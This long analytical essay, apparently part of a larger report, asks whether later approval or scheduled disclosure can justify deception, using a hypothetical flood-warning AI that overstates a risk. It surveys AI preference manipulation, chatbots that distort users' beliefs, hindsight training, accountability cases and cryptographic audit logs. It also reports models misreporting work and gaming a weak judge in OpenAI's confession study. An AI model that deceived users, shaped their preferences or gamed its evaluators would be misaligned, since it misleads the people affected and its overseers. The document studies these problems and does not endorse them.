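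The cautious objective also depends on what counts as inaction, so it could permit the lie in the flood case. Suppose inaction means giving no warning, which residents would score at −50 by any standards. By their original standards, they score an honest warning at +20 and an overstated one at −10. By the standards they would have after a year of hearing that the lie saved them, they score the honest warning at +20 and the overstated one at +40. Both warnings score higher than silence by either set of standards, and neither scores higher than the other by both, so ParetoUD permits the lie. If inaction means giving the honest warning, ParetoUD rules out the lie because it scores lower by the original standards. These scores are invented, but anyone applying the rule would have to choose a baseline.

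The scores also cannot show which changes in a person are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues describe a tired woman, Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudge beforehand but is glad of it afterwards, and her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the system to convert Bob. Any rule that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike. As with parents and teachers, whether the later approval counts depends on how the change came about, which is not recorded in the scores.

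The paper is theoretical, and its examples show that each objective can go wrong but not how often. It also assumes that the designers already know every set of standards a person could have and how each action would change them. In practice, they would have to estimate both from people's behaviour, which is a harder problem.

Later papers mostly address which changes should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral judgements shift over time, suggests following changes that reflect well-formed preferences and ignoring others, which requires knowing what caused each change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that ParetoUD's caution becomes trivial unless designers add a way to evaluate changes in preference. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern to assistants that adapt to each user, because they treat the user's current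 preferences as a fixed target. All of these arguments still leave a moral judgement to be made about which influences are acceptable.

### What users approve of

Evidence from real users shows how approval can go wrong as a training signal. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. They used language models to look for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their own values.

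Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe risks each occurred at rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. At that 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. These ratings cover whole conversations, and only some users give them, so they cannot show how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. But nothing in them suggests that users noticed the risk and disliked it.

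The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the December conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it immediately. A typical complaint was "it wasn't me". By contrast, most people who had adopted a conspiracy theory with Claude's encouragement still believed it, even after ending relationships or losing money because of it.

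The ratings differed in the same way. Conversations in which users had taken on false beliefs got more thumbs-up than average, while those in which they had acted or judged against their own values got far fewer. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers often identified the second group by the users' regret. But the difference is still consistent with users rating the chatbot badly if they realise that something has gone wrong and well if they never do.

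A user who still believes in the plot against him hasn't learned the truth, so his thumbs-up is not later approval in the sense used here. In most of these cases the chatbot agreed with suspicions the user already had, and it rarely invented facts, so many of them may not be deception either. But training on such ratings would penalize a system only for the harms users discover and reward it for the rest. Later regret would correct this only if users came back to report it, and Sharma and colleagues could see only regret that users expressed in the same conversation.

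Developers don't usually train directly on thumbs-up ratings alone. One common method uses a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people prefer and then scores the chatbot's outputs. The researchers tested one by generating 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not change the rate of harmful replies much. On this test, the preference model's scores did not reflect users' apparent preference for harmful replies, but they did little to screen those replies out.

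### Showing people how things turned out

One remedy is to collect ratings after people have seen the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that people who rate a chatbot straight after talking to it are partly predicting how well its advice will work out. The chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making them too optimistic. People who have already seen the result have less to predict.

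Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the researchers simulated them. In their main setting, a chatbot helped a customer choose between three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A second language model played the customer, chose what to buy, and learned whether the product met the customer's needs before rating the chatbot. For comparison, the researchers trained another chatbot on ratings given before the result was known. In one example, where the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, that chatbot falsely said that two of the products had it, while the chatbot trained with hindsight truthfully said that none did.

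They then tested both chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (maximum 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

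Before they knew the result, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so no one could have told from their immediate ratings which one was misleading them. Hindsight training also seems to have had wider benefits. On separate tests for invented facts, the chatbot trained with hindsight did better than the original model, and the one trained on immediate ratings did slightly worse.

This is good evidence that training on better-informed approval can reduce deception, at least in simple shopping decisions. But the customers' standards stayed the same. A man who needed an 8K television still needed one after learning that he hadn't bought one. The theory behind the method also holds the person's preferences fixed, so it does not address Bob's case, where the altered Bob can see everything that happened to him and still give it +100.

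Ratings given in hindsight can also reward a lie that turns out well. Liang and colleagues measure the usefulness of a suitable purchase by dividing the price of the cheapest suitable product by the price the customer paid. Suppose two televisions meet a customer's needs, one costing $500 and the other $1,000, and he is about to buy the $1,000 one, which would score 0.5. If the chatbot falsely tells him that the $1,000 television lacks 8K, he buys the cheaper one and the score rises to 1. He learns that his new television has 8K, gives the chatbot a good rating, and never finds out that it lied. In the experiment, lies were penalized because they led to bad purchases. The lie about the flood is meant to lead to good decisions, so people would have to know about the deception as well as the outcome for their ratings to count against it.

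Even then, the ratings would depend on which outcomes people see. In an invented example where residents know what the system did, 90% approve of an overstated flood warning after a flood, and 60% approve of an honest one. When no flood comes, 20% approve of the overstated warning and 80% approve of the honest one. If the simulation includes floods 30% of the time, the overstated warning averages 41% approval and the honest one 74%. If the owners collect ratings only after floods, when people are most likely to respond, the overstated warning scores 30 points higher. A simulation can avoid this selection if its outcomes occur at realistic rates, though raters may still be swayed by the outcome they see.

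*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach, treating people's preferences as judgements about where a reply is likely to lead compared with the alternatives. It reassesses earlier steps once there is a verifiable outcome. This suits proofs and computer programs, because their correctness can be checked. It is harder to see what would verify that a resident's new attitude to being deceived is better than his old one.

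### What people would want if they knew more

If the system can shape people's approval, designers might look for approval that it could not have shaped. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as a goal for a very powerful AI. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. "Coherent" refers to the wishes these improved people would agree on.

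This gives a plausible answer in some cases where actual approval fails. If Bob knew more, he would presumably see through the conspiracy theories. A resident who properly understood the 30% figure might welcome stronger encouragement to leave, or might still insist on staying. In either case, the aim is to do what he would want if he understood better, and the owners' account of how much good they did him would have no special weight.

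Carroll and colleagues classify it as an attempt to choose one set of standards as correct, and doubt that anyone could discover those standards. Nobody can interview the improved people, so researchers would have to infer their wishes from what actual people say and do, and correct for every bias and mistake. No known method can do this reliably, and several sets of standards might remain even after all the corrections.

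The instructions for improving people also involve moral choices. Giving Bob more accurate information may be uncontroversial, but making him more like the person he wishes to be could take him further from his original values, because the altered Bob may wish to be an even more devoted conspiracy theorist. A designer could avoid this by starting from Bob as he was before he met the system. This would give his original wishes more authority, a choice the designer would need to defend in cases like Diana's.

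Even a system that follows the right standards may not leave people holding them. Judged by Derek's ambition, the system should make him a poet, although he would then lose the ambition and hate his life. A full extrapolation might account for this, but following one fixed set of standards does not in general require a system to keep people attached to them.

A further difficulty with using extrapolated volition to justify a deception is that the approval is hypothetical. It comes from people who will never exist, and the deceiver is likely to be the one predicting it. As with Simmons's fully rational people, appealing to these people's agreement is a way of arguing that the lie is a good one.

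### A chain of trusted judges

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, suggests a less idealised way to choose the judge than imagining a perfected person. People can trust a slightly later version of themselves, who then decides whom to trust next. A resident might trust herself tomorrow, provided she spends the day safely, talking to people she chose and reading what she likes. Tomorrow she makes the same decision about the following day. After many steps, the judge who gives the verdict is someone who has had far more time to think, and each judge gets her authority from the one before.

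The chain has two advantages over extrapolated volition. Every judge is a person who could exist, and nobody has to describe perfect wisdom in advance. The chain is also stricter than asking residents what they think after twelve months, because a resident could refuse to pass her authority to anyone who had spent the year reading the owners' publicity.

The obvious weakness is that small mistakes add up. If each day's choice of judge has a 99% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all 365 choices in a year are sound is under 3%. If each choice has a 99.9% chance, the chance for the whole year is about 69%. Later judges might notice and repair some mistakes, but a judge whose standards have already shifted may not recognize them as mistakes. Bob could reach his altered standards in the same way if he watched one mildly misleading video a day and decided each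 evening that he was still trustworthy enough to judge the next one.

The first judge must also be trustworthy. If the system influenced her before the chain began, every later judge's authority comes from someone the system had already shaped.

She also has to know what will happen to the next judge. If an AI system controls much of what people read, only the system may know whether it has manipulated them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is mainly about how to get an AI to report what it knows when people can't check, for instance when it could have tampered with the cameras they rely on. The chain needs a solution to that problem, or another reliable source of information about each judge's surroundings. The flood-warning system would be a poor source because it has already lied to residents.

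If the chain exists only in the system's predictions, its approval is still hypothetical. Residents could build a short, real chain by choosing a panel before the flood season, giving it access to the system's plans, and letting it name its successors. The town would then know who was judging on its behalf and could replace them. But such a panel, like the jury that reads the plan before the announcement, could forbid the lie.

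## Does disclosure at a later date count as accountability?

Suppose the town never appoints such a panel, and the owners of the flood-warning system keep their promise to reveal the overstatement after twelve months. They might admit that nobody authorised the lie but say that disclosing it makes them accountable. People often use the word this loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complains that the concept has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrower definition, which we can use to check the owners' claim.

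### What disclosure supplies

Bovens, a professor of public administration, breaks accountability down into seven elements. The first is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The table applies all seven to a case in which the owners do nothing except publish a statement after twelve months.

| Element | Does the statement supply it? |
|---|---|
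| An actor related to a forum | There is an actor, but it addresses nobody in particular |
| The actor has to give an account | Only if the owners cannot drop their promise |
| It explains and justifies | Partly, since the owners choose what to explain |
| The account concerns its own conduct | Yes |
| The forum can ask questions | No |
| The forum can pass judgement | Residents can form opinions, but no body has to reach a verdict |
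| The actor may face consequences | Perhaps some bad publicity |

A disclosure can come later and still count as accountability. Bovens says that accountability is retrospective by nature. A company that publishes its accounts in April for the previous year is still being accountable. Bovens also allows an actor to take on the obligation voluntarily, as a company does when it pays for an audit that no law requires. But the actor has to feel obliged to come forward, and Bovens doesn't count propaganda or general information for the public as giving an account.

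Bovens also thinks accountability requires that consequences be possible, even if nobody imposes any. They can be informal, as when bad publicity ruined the image of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism. The owners' statement might do similar damage to their image if a newspaper reported it. Disclosure can therefore lead to accountability by giving a forum information it can act on. To be accountable in his sense, the owners would also have to do something like answer questions at a council hearing and risk losing their contract.

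### Who decides what comes out

Even a forum with real powers depends on information that the people it oversees may control. The political theorist Rahul Sagar makes this argument about the American presidency in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). He asks how to stop a state that needs secrets from using them to hide wrongdoing, and concludes that the usual overseers cannot.

Jason Manosevitz's review of *Secrets and Leaks*, published by the CIA, sets out his reasons. Judges have trouble estimating how much harm a disclosure would do, so they tend to defer to the government. Congress relies on the executive branch to report its own actions. A few members receive secret briefings, but they can't lawfully reveal what they hear or investigate it in public. But Congress investigates well once someone else has exposed a secret.

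According to the Claremont Review of Books, Sagar argues that if a small group of legislators could see everything, the public would start to suspect them, since it could not see how they did their job either. Later disclosure does not solve the problem. In an earlier paper, *Who Holds the Balance?* (2009), he argues that the executive's control over secrets can also hinder judgement in retrospect, and that partisanship can undermine that judgement even when the information does come out.

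Sagar concludes that leaks are the most effective check, but he is unhappy about this because leakers are unelected and may misjudge the danger. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics* lists three conditions he sets for a justified leak: it must concern an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, and pose no disproportionate threat to public safety. An engineer who told the local paper about the flood system in the third month might meet all three. The owners would then no longer control the date or contents of the disclosure.

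### The case for waiting

Some policies fail if anyone announces them. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) cites the political theorist Dennis Thompson's view that democratic values, usually invoked against secrecy, also supply some of the strongest arguments for it. If voters want their government to rescue hostages, they presumably don't want it to publish the route first. Disclosure at a later date lets them judge the operation when the information can no longer wreck it. Like the argument for closed meetings that a public can approve in advance, this is a defence of withholding information, and a further argument is needed to defend lying.

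Governments also say that officials need privacy to think. The Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2026) describes the British government's refusal to release the minutes of Cabinet meetings about military action in Iraq. The attorney general argued that ministers "must have the confidence to challenge each other in private".

These reasons support delays of different lengths. The need to protect a rescue ends when the hostages are home, but ministers may want their candid discussions kept secret for as long as they are in politics, which is also when a parliament could dismiss them for what they said.

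A known disclosure date might also restrain officials before they act. Bovens notes that accountability is partly about prevention and anticipation, and an official who expects voters to read her memo next year has a reason to write one she can defend. The effect is presumably weaker the further away the date is. Suppose a fifth of officials leave their posts each year. About 98% would still be there after a month, 80% after a year, and one in 800 after thirty years. Those who had left might still care about their reputations, but nobody could remove them from office.

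### A chancellor's denials

In the summer of 1949 the official exchange rate was $4.03 to the pound. Britain was running short of gold and dollars, and traders expected the government to devalue the pound by lowering the rate. Sir Stafford Cripps, the chancellor of the exchequer, had long denied that it would. The Press, in *No Devaluation of Sterling* (1948), reported him saying that there was no possibility of devaluation and that it would be suicidal. On 6 July 1949 he told the House of Commons that the government had "not the slightest intention of devaluing the pound". On 18 September the government cut the rate to $2.80.

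He could not give notice because anyone who knew the plan could have profited at the expense of Britain's reserves. Exchange controls and fees aside, they could have turned £1,000 into $4,030 the day before and back into £1,439 the day after. The secrecy also harmed people who believed the denials. An American exporter who had held on to £1,000 could now exchange it for only $2,800 rather than $4,030.

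Cripps maintained that his July denial was true when he made it. According to Hansard (1949), the official record of Parliament, he explained that the government changed its mind only after he returned from abroad on 19 August. If so, the July denial was not a deception. The September denials are harder to excuse. Chronicle (Levin)'s *Whitehall Continues To Deny Rumours* (1949), a Reuters report in a New Zealand newspaper, shows that on 15 September the British government was still denying any intention to devalue. By then, Cripps had already told the Americans and Canadians of the plan. The officials who spoke to the press may not have known the truth, but the ministers who failed to correct the denials did.

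This deception lasted a month at most, and Cripps was still chancellor when it ended. Nine days after the devaluation he explained himself to the Commons and asked it to approve the new rate. The opposition proposed an amendment saying that he had acted contrary to all his assurances.

According to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1949), Winston Churchill, the opposition leader, accepted that the secret had to be kept. He congratulated Cripps, with some sarcasm, on his part in "the necessary process of deception". But he had seen nine quotations in which Cripps opposed devaluation, and he said nobody could now trust anything Cripps said as chancellor. Cripps had to listen to this with a general election approaching. All seven of Bovens's elements were present, although the government's large majority made a defeat in the Commons unlikely.

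The Commons did not represent everyone the denials had misled. The American exporter, for example, had no member of Parliament to complain to. Churchill thought the secret had perhaps been too well kept from friendly countries such as France, whose finance minister heard only two days beforehand.

Cripps also told the Commons that even if he had meant to devalue in July, "no responsible Minister" could have admitted it. The Spectator (1949) describes a row that had already broken out in the press. The *Manchester Guardian* had defended what it called "necessary untruthfulness", and some of its readers were appalled. The Spectator's columnist thought Cripps had not lied, but that he was good enough at non-committal answers to have avoided a flat denial if necessary.

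Non-committal answers work only if a chancellor gives them every time. Once Cripps had spent a year denying that he would devalue, a sudden "no comment" would have started a run on the pound. But his own rule has a similar weakness, because traders learn nothing from a denial if every responsible chancellor denies a coming devaluation. Residents who knew the flood system's policy would likewise have less reason to heed its warnings.

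Politicians may also draw a different lesson from being found out than the public would like. Harold Wilson was a minister in 1949 and prime minister in the 1960s, when the pound was in trouble again. *What's the context? 18 November 1967 devaluation of sterling* (History of Government blog, 2017) says he was very reluctant to devalue because he remembered how the first devaluation had damaged the government. That fear of devaluing would not stop a chancellor from lying about it.

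### The files that left the colonies

Many countries rely on a schedule for opening official files to disclose secrets that outlast a government. British law required secret state records to become public after 30 years, according to VICE News' *Hanslope Park*, though departments could get permission to keep some longer. The files of Britain's former colonies show how officials can get around such a schedule without openly breaking it.

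As the colonies approached independence, British officials had to decide which papers to leave behind. Anthony Cary, a former high commissioner to Canada, later investigated what happened. His report, *The Migrated Archives* (2011), quotes a May 1961 telegram in which the Colonial Office said that new governments should not receive papers that might embarrass the British government, its police or its soldiers. Officials destroyed a great many such papers and shipped others to Britain. About 1,500 files came from Kenya in 1963, many of them about the Emergency, when the colonial government fought the Mau Mau rebellion and held suspects in detention camps.

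Under a 30-year rule, the last of the Kenyan files should have opened in the early 1990s. They stayed closed because the Foreign Office and the national archive could not settle whether they were British public records. Mandy Banton (2023), in *A ‘legacy of suspicion’*, reports that the lord chancellor decided in 1976 that they were not, and that the government obtained a contrary legal opinion in 2011 but has refused to publish it. In the meantime the files stayed in storage, and nobody had to open them or ask permission to keep them closed.

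Kenya asked Britain to return its colonial files in 1967. Britain refused, partly because returning some files would draw attention to others. In 2005 a researcher asked the Foreign Office for a report by Kenya's former governor, Evelyn Baring. The researcher said it described Baring's discovery that his own administration had deceived him about organised violence against detainees. The staff who handled the request did not think to search the colonial files.

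A year later, lawyers asked about undisclosed documents on behalf of Kenyans who said the colonial authorities had abused them. An official replied internally that "as far as we can see" everything had gone to the national archive. The Foreign Office instead wrote to the lawyers that its records showed this, and the government's solicitors later asserted flatly that all the information was in the public domain.

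The assurance was false, but it is unclear whether it was a deception. Cary accepted that the official who made the search had not meant to withhold anything. He blamed weak management and lost knowledge, though he also thought that some staff had only half believed the files were unimportant and had treated them as "a sort of guilty secret". Tony Badger, the historian who oversaw the files' release, judged the history as a whole more harshly. VICE quotes him as saying that there was clearly "an intention with the migrated archives not to let people know". Both may be right, since the first officials could have hidden the files on purpose, and their successors, forty years later, could have misled a court unintentionally by repeating the story without checking it.

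The files came to light through a historian's research, not through the schedule. In December 2010 the historian, who was working for the claimants, cited an old official note, by then on the public record, that described 300 boxes of Kenyan papers. Staff at the store recognised the description within weeks. William Hague (2011), the foreign secretary, told Parliament about the collection in May 2011. Hansard (2013) records that the last batch opened in November 2013, by which time an official who was 40 when the telegram was sent would have been 92.

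Disclosure still did some good after half a century. Some of the people who had been in the camps were alive, the British state still existed, and a court could order it to produce documents. The Kenyan veterans won compensation. But they got it by suing, and the money came from the state, not from the officials who ran the camps or chose which papers to burn.

The record is also permanently incomplete. An archival researcher interviewed in VICE's *Here’s What the British Government Has Been Hiding from You* found evidence that eleven boxes of Kenyan files were destroyed in London around 1980, and nobody knows what was in them. History Workshop adds that the lists of destroyed files are missing too. VICE News found that some of the Foreign Office officials reviewing the surviving papers were censoring documents they had written themselves as diplomats, which clearly illustrates Sagar's point.

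Concealment on this scale also makes later explanations harder to believe, even when they are true. In 2022 the national archive withdrew the colonial files for several months without saying why, and many researchers suspected a political motive. The reason turned out to be a warning label about poisonous insecticide, and Banton reports that the documents released afterwards gave no sign of any other reason. The archive had handled the withdrawal badly, but the researchers had been suspicious for decades.

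### The deceptions nobody hears about

Deceivers usually have more reason to reveal the lies that did good. Suppose a government carries out 100 deceptions, of which 50 do good and 50 do harm. It later discloses 45 of the good ones and 10 of the harmful ones, so 40 of the 45 that stay secret did harm. The public sees only the disclosed deceptions and concludes that 82% of deceptions do good, when the true rate is 50%.

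A public that approves of official deception because of the 82% figure is relying on a sample the deceivers chose. Even if all 55 disclosures are honest and complete, studying them will not reveal the error, because it comes from the missing cases.

The selection also makes a disclosure date less of a deterrent. In this example, an official whose deception goes wrong has an 80% chance that it will never come out, so he may fear the date less than the public imagines.

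Leaks can correct some of the bias. If journalists uncover 20 of the 40 hidden failures, the public sees 45 successes and 30 failures, a success rate of 60%. But leaks are selective too, since few people risk their careers to reveal a lie that benefited everyone. If leaks were the only source, the public might conclude that deception never works.

People could judge the success rate better if they knew how many cases were missing. If they know that there were 100 deceptions and that they have seen 55, the true success rate must lie between 45%, if all the hidden ones did harm, and 90%, if all of them did good. Even this wide range should stop anyone from quoting 82% with confidence. The Foreign Office's *Colonial administration files* page provides similar information. At Badger's request, the department published figures for the files it was keeping closed or had retained. Such figures can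 be reassuring only if the list of files is complete, and Hague (2014) told Parliament about a further 600,000 or so files in other "special collections".

A better check would be for an outside body to pick 20 of the 100 deceptions at random and publish them all, whether they succeeded or failed. On average, ten would be successes and ten failures. Any one draw might include eight or twelve successes, but nobody could have arranged the result.

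### When a late disclosure still works

Late disclosure is most useful when there is still something to decide. When the flood system's owners publish their statement, the town can switch the system off, forbid another overstatement or hire someone else. But the town can't restore the week the shopkeeper lost or undo a death on the road. If a deception might do permanent harm, disclosure can at best lead to compensation for it, so somebody outside the deceiver's control needs to examine the plan beforehand.

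It must also still be possible to hold the people responsible to account, as it was with Cripps but not with the men who wrote the 1961 telegram. Even with a delay of only twelve months, the owners could sell the company in the tenth month, and the buyer could truthfully say that it had deceived nobody. The town could guard against this by making the original owners leave a deposit that it returns only after the hearing. After longer delays, the institution will usually have to answer in place of the individuals, as the British state did, and this will restrain the individuals less.

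Records have to be complete, including the failures and the alternatives that the deceiver rejected. In the Iran-Contra affair, Poindexter was able to erase the record of an approval on his own because he tore up the only signed copy. The owners should therefore lodge their plan with someone else before they make the announcement, along with the 30% estimate and a numbered entry in a register of every deception they attempt. Tamper-evident records would also help, but they can't include what nobody wrote down, and some officials will settle awkward points by telephone if they expect strangers to read their files.

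Finally, the deceiver must not be able to move the date. After twelve months, the owners will be able to argue for delay because another flood season is coming and residents who learn of the lie may ignore the next warning. They could make the same argument just as well a year later, and they may even be sincere. Delay is sometimes justified, for instance to protect an informer, though the informer's name could be removed instead. The decision should belong to a body that gains nothing from the secret, such as a court that already holds the sealed file. To give the owners another six months, the judge would have to announce publicly that a disclosure about the flood warnings was due and that she had postponed it. Residents would not yet know what the system had done, but they could start asking questions.

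## What can audit logs and scheduled disclosure add when the deceiver is an AI system?

A sealed file is useful only if someone wrote it honestly and handed it over. When the deceiver is an AI system, software can write the file while the system works, and the owners can immediately publish a digital fingerprint that lets anyone check later whether the file has changed. The owners of the flood-warning system could also prevent anyone, including the system, from destroying the record the way Poindexter destroyed the Iran finding. These measures would nearly eliminate the problem of altered records but would help much less with records that were false or incomplete from the start.

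### A record nobody can quietly rewrite

Suppose the system's log for the day of the announcement has three entries: its estimate of the chance of a flood, the chance it announced, and the number of months until disclosure. A year later, the owners might be tempted to change the estimate from 30% to 60% before the residents vote.

A *cryptographic hash function* makes such changes easy to detect. It turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, 64 in one widely used function. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, so the string can serve as the file's fingerprint.

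The system can chain its entries together by hashing each new entry along with the previous fingerprint. If H is the hash function and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the entries, the fingerprints are:

F₁ = H(m₁), F₂ = H(F₁, m₂), F₃ = H(F₂, m₃)

The last fingerprint depends on every entry before it. A toy version uses simple arithmetic instead of a real hash function. Starting from zero, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint.

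| Entry | Original log | Fingerprint | Altered log | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a flood (%) | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Announced chance (%) | 100 | 12 | 100 | 21 |
| Months until disclosure | 12 | 35 | 12 | 28 |

On the day of the announcement, the system publishes the number 35, calculated from its log. A year later, the owners release the log, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result is 28, somebody has changed an entry.

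An owner can easily cheat the toy version by changing the estimate to 60 and the delay to 19 months, which gives 35 again. With a real hash function, nobody knows how to calculate a second change that would restore the fingerprint, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, far too many for trial and error to work.

The owners must also publish the fingerprint somewhere they cannot edit it, such as a newspaper or a public ledger where entries can be added but not deleted. If they held the only copy, they could alter the log, recompute the chain and replace the fingerprint.

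### Sealing the contents until the date

A plain fingerprint could reveal the secret. A reporter who guessed the wording of the first entry could hash it with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which result matched the fingerprint. To prevent this, the system adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveals the number only when the log opens. Cryptographers call the result a *commitment*. Nobody can read the entry from it, and the writer cannot later swap the entry for another.

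Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system of this kind for American courts. Judges approve police requests for data held by technology companies, and often seal the orders so that suspects do not find out. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but courts often forget to lift them. Someone who wanted to know whether the police had obtained her emails would have to discover that a sealed order existed, confirm that the seal had expired, and ask the right courthouse for the order. Under the proposal, a judge would post a cryptographic commitment to each order on a public ledger, along with the seal's expiry date. Anyone could then see when an order was overdue for unsealing.

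A posted date would also make it harder for the flood system's owners to delay disclosure. But a notice saying that a sealed file about today's warning would open in a year would make residents suspicious. Similarly, Frankle and colleagues note that in a district with little crime, just knowing that a judge had approved surveillance could put a criminal gang on its guard. The flood system could make the notice for the day of the lie look like all the others by committing to a log every day, including days when it tells the truth or says nothing, and opening each log after twelve months.

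Daily commitments would not be enough if the owners could choose which ones to open. They could seal two estimates on the same morning, one of 30% and one of 60%, and later open whichever suited them. Numbering the entries and requiring the owners to open all of them would reveal both estimates. If the owners refused to open an entry or claimed to have lost the random number, the town could presume that the entry was unfavorable to them, as American federal courts may when someone deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

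It would be safer to give the contents to an independent body from the start. Any single holder might lose the key or leak it, but secret sharing can split the key between, say, a court, a university and a neighbouring town, so that any two of them can open the log together but none can open it alone. Suppose each holder independently has a 10% chance of failing to produce its share on the disclosure date and a 5% chance of leaking it early. The log would then fail to open 2.8% of the time and leak early 0.7% of the time, compared with 10% and 5% if one equally reliable holder had the whole key. The real figures would be worse if one minister could put pressure on all three holders. The AI system should have no share of the key and no authority over the date.

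The town would still have to decide whether the independent body may read the log before the disclosure date. If it may, it will learn that the warning is false while families are still packing their cars, and must choose between telling them and helping to keep the secret. Otherwise, nobody outside the company will know about the lie for twelve months, so the log can help people judge the deception afterwards but cannot protect anyone from it.

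### What an intact record leaves open

When the log opens, residents can be confident that the system had recorded its estimate of 30% by the time it published the fingerprint. The owners cannot raise the figure before the vote, or claim after a flood that they had known it was coming. Outsiders who are asked to judge the decision without knowing how it turned out can read a file that the owners could not edit afterwards.

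But a hash function works equally well on a false entry. If the system estimated 30% and wrote down 60%, the chain will protect the 60%. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that a log matches what happened. Their design relies partly on people who can detect each other's lies. For example, a company sees the request the police send and can tell the judge if the police committed to a different one. If the police and the company collude, they can post nothing, or post lies that agree with each other. The last safeguard is then a judge who checks the ledger when the data is used as evidence in court.

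Other organisations could check the flood system's log in a similar way. The river authority knows which water levels it reported, and the radio station knows which message it broadcast. With those levels and a preserved copy of the forecasting software, an outsider could rerun the forecast and see whether it gives 30%. If the software uses random numbers, the log must also include the starting value that generated them. Otherwise the owners could run the forecast twenty times and record only the result they liked. These checks would not reveal anything that left no trace outside the company, such as a rejected plan to send buses.

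A complete log may also show that the system followed a bad rule. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the system could prove that every announcement followed a rule it had committed to, while keeping the rule secret. Goldwasser and Park propose using cryptography this way for secret laws in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*. The proof would rule out ad hoc announcements, but it would give residents little comfort if they were not allowed to read the rule, especially if they later learned that it told the system to call an event certain whenever its chance reached 30%.

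Kim (2017) similarly argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent automated decisions from being discriminatory, because the causes of discrimination often lie in society and not in the code. The flood log might show that the system sent the same message to every street, yet contain nothing about the residents who had no car.

Cryptography could at least help with the problem in the earlier example, where official deception looked so successful because its failures were missing from the record. Frankle and colleagues show how hundreds of courts could compute totals, such as the number of orders sent to one company, without revealing their individual cases to each other. The holders of the flood log could likewise publish the number of overstated warnings each year without identifying them. Residents would then know how many deceptions to expect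 when the logs opened, but they would also know how much to discount the next warning.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide the systems, and the organisations that use them, to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring or policing, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

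A flood-warning system might not count as high-risk. If it did, the owners might lawfully delete the log after six months, before residents were due to see it at twelve. A regulator could argue that a longer retention period was appropriate, but it would first have to know that the log was worth keeping. The Act lets regulators ask for logs, but it does not require companies to publish fingerprints of them or deposit copies with anyone else. It treats logs mainly as a way to detect risks and monitor how a system works, and sets no date for making them public.

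### Asking the system to confess

The log may also include the system's reason for overstating the risk. The owners presumably hope it did so because an honest warning would have left another 40,000 people in the path of a flood, and that may be the real reason. But if they trained the system on residents' approval, it may have learned to make whichever announcements people reward and then give a respectable reason for them.

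Developers can train an AI system to give more honest explanations. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after answering a request. The confession had to list the instructions the model should have followed, assess whether it had followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. A separate model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score had no effect on the score for the original answer. GPT-5 Thinking could therefore admit to cheating without losing the reward it had gained by cheating.

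In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and labelled them "(12)" and "(18)" anyway. In its confession, it wrote that the counts were wrong.

The model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of tests designed to provoke misconduct. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of the tests, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. The researchers say that nearly all the failures to confess came from confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake.

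The researchers also trained the model with a weak judge. As the model learned to fool the judge, its answers got worse but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was an easy way to score well. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

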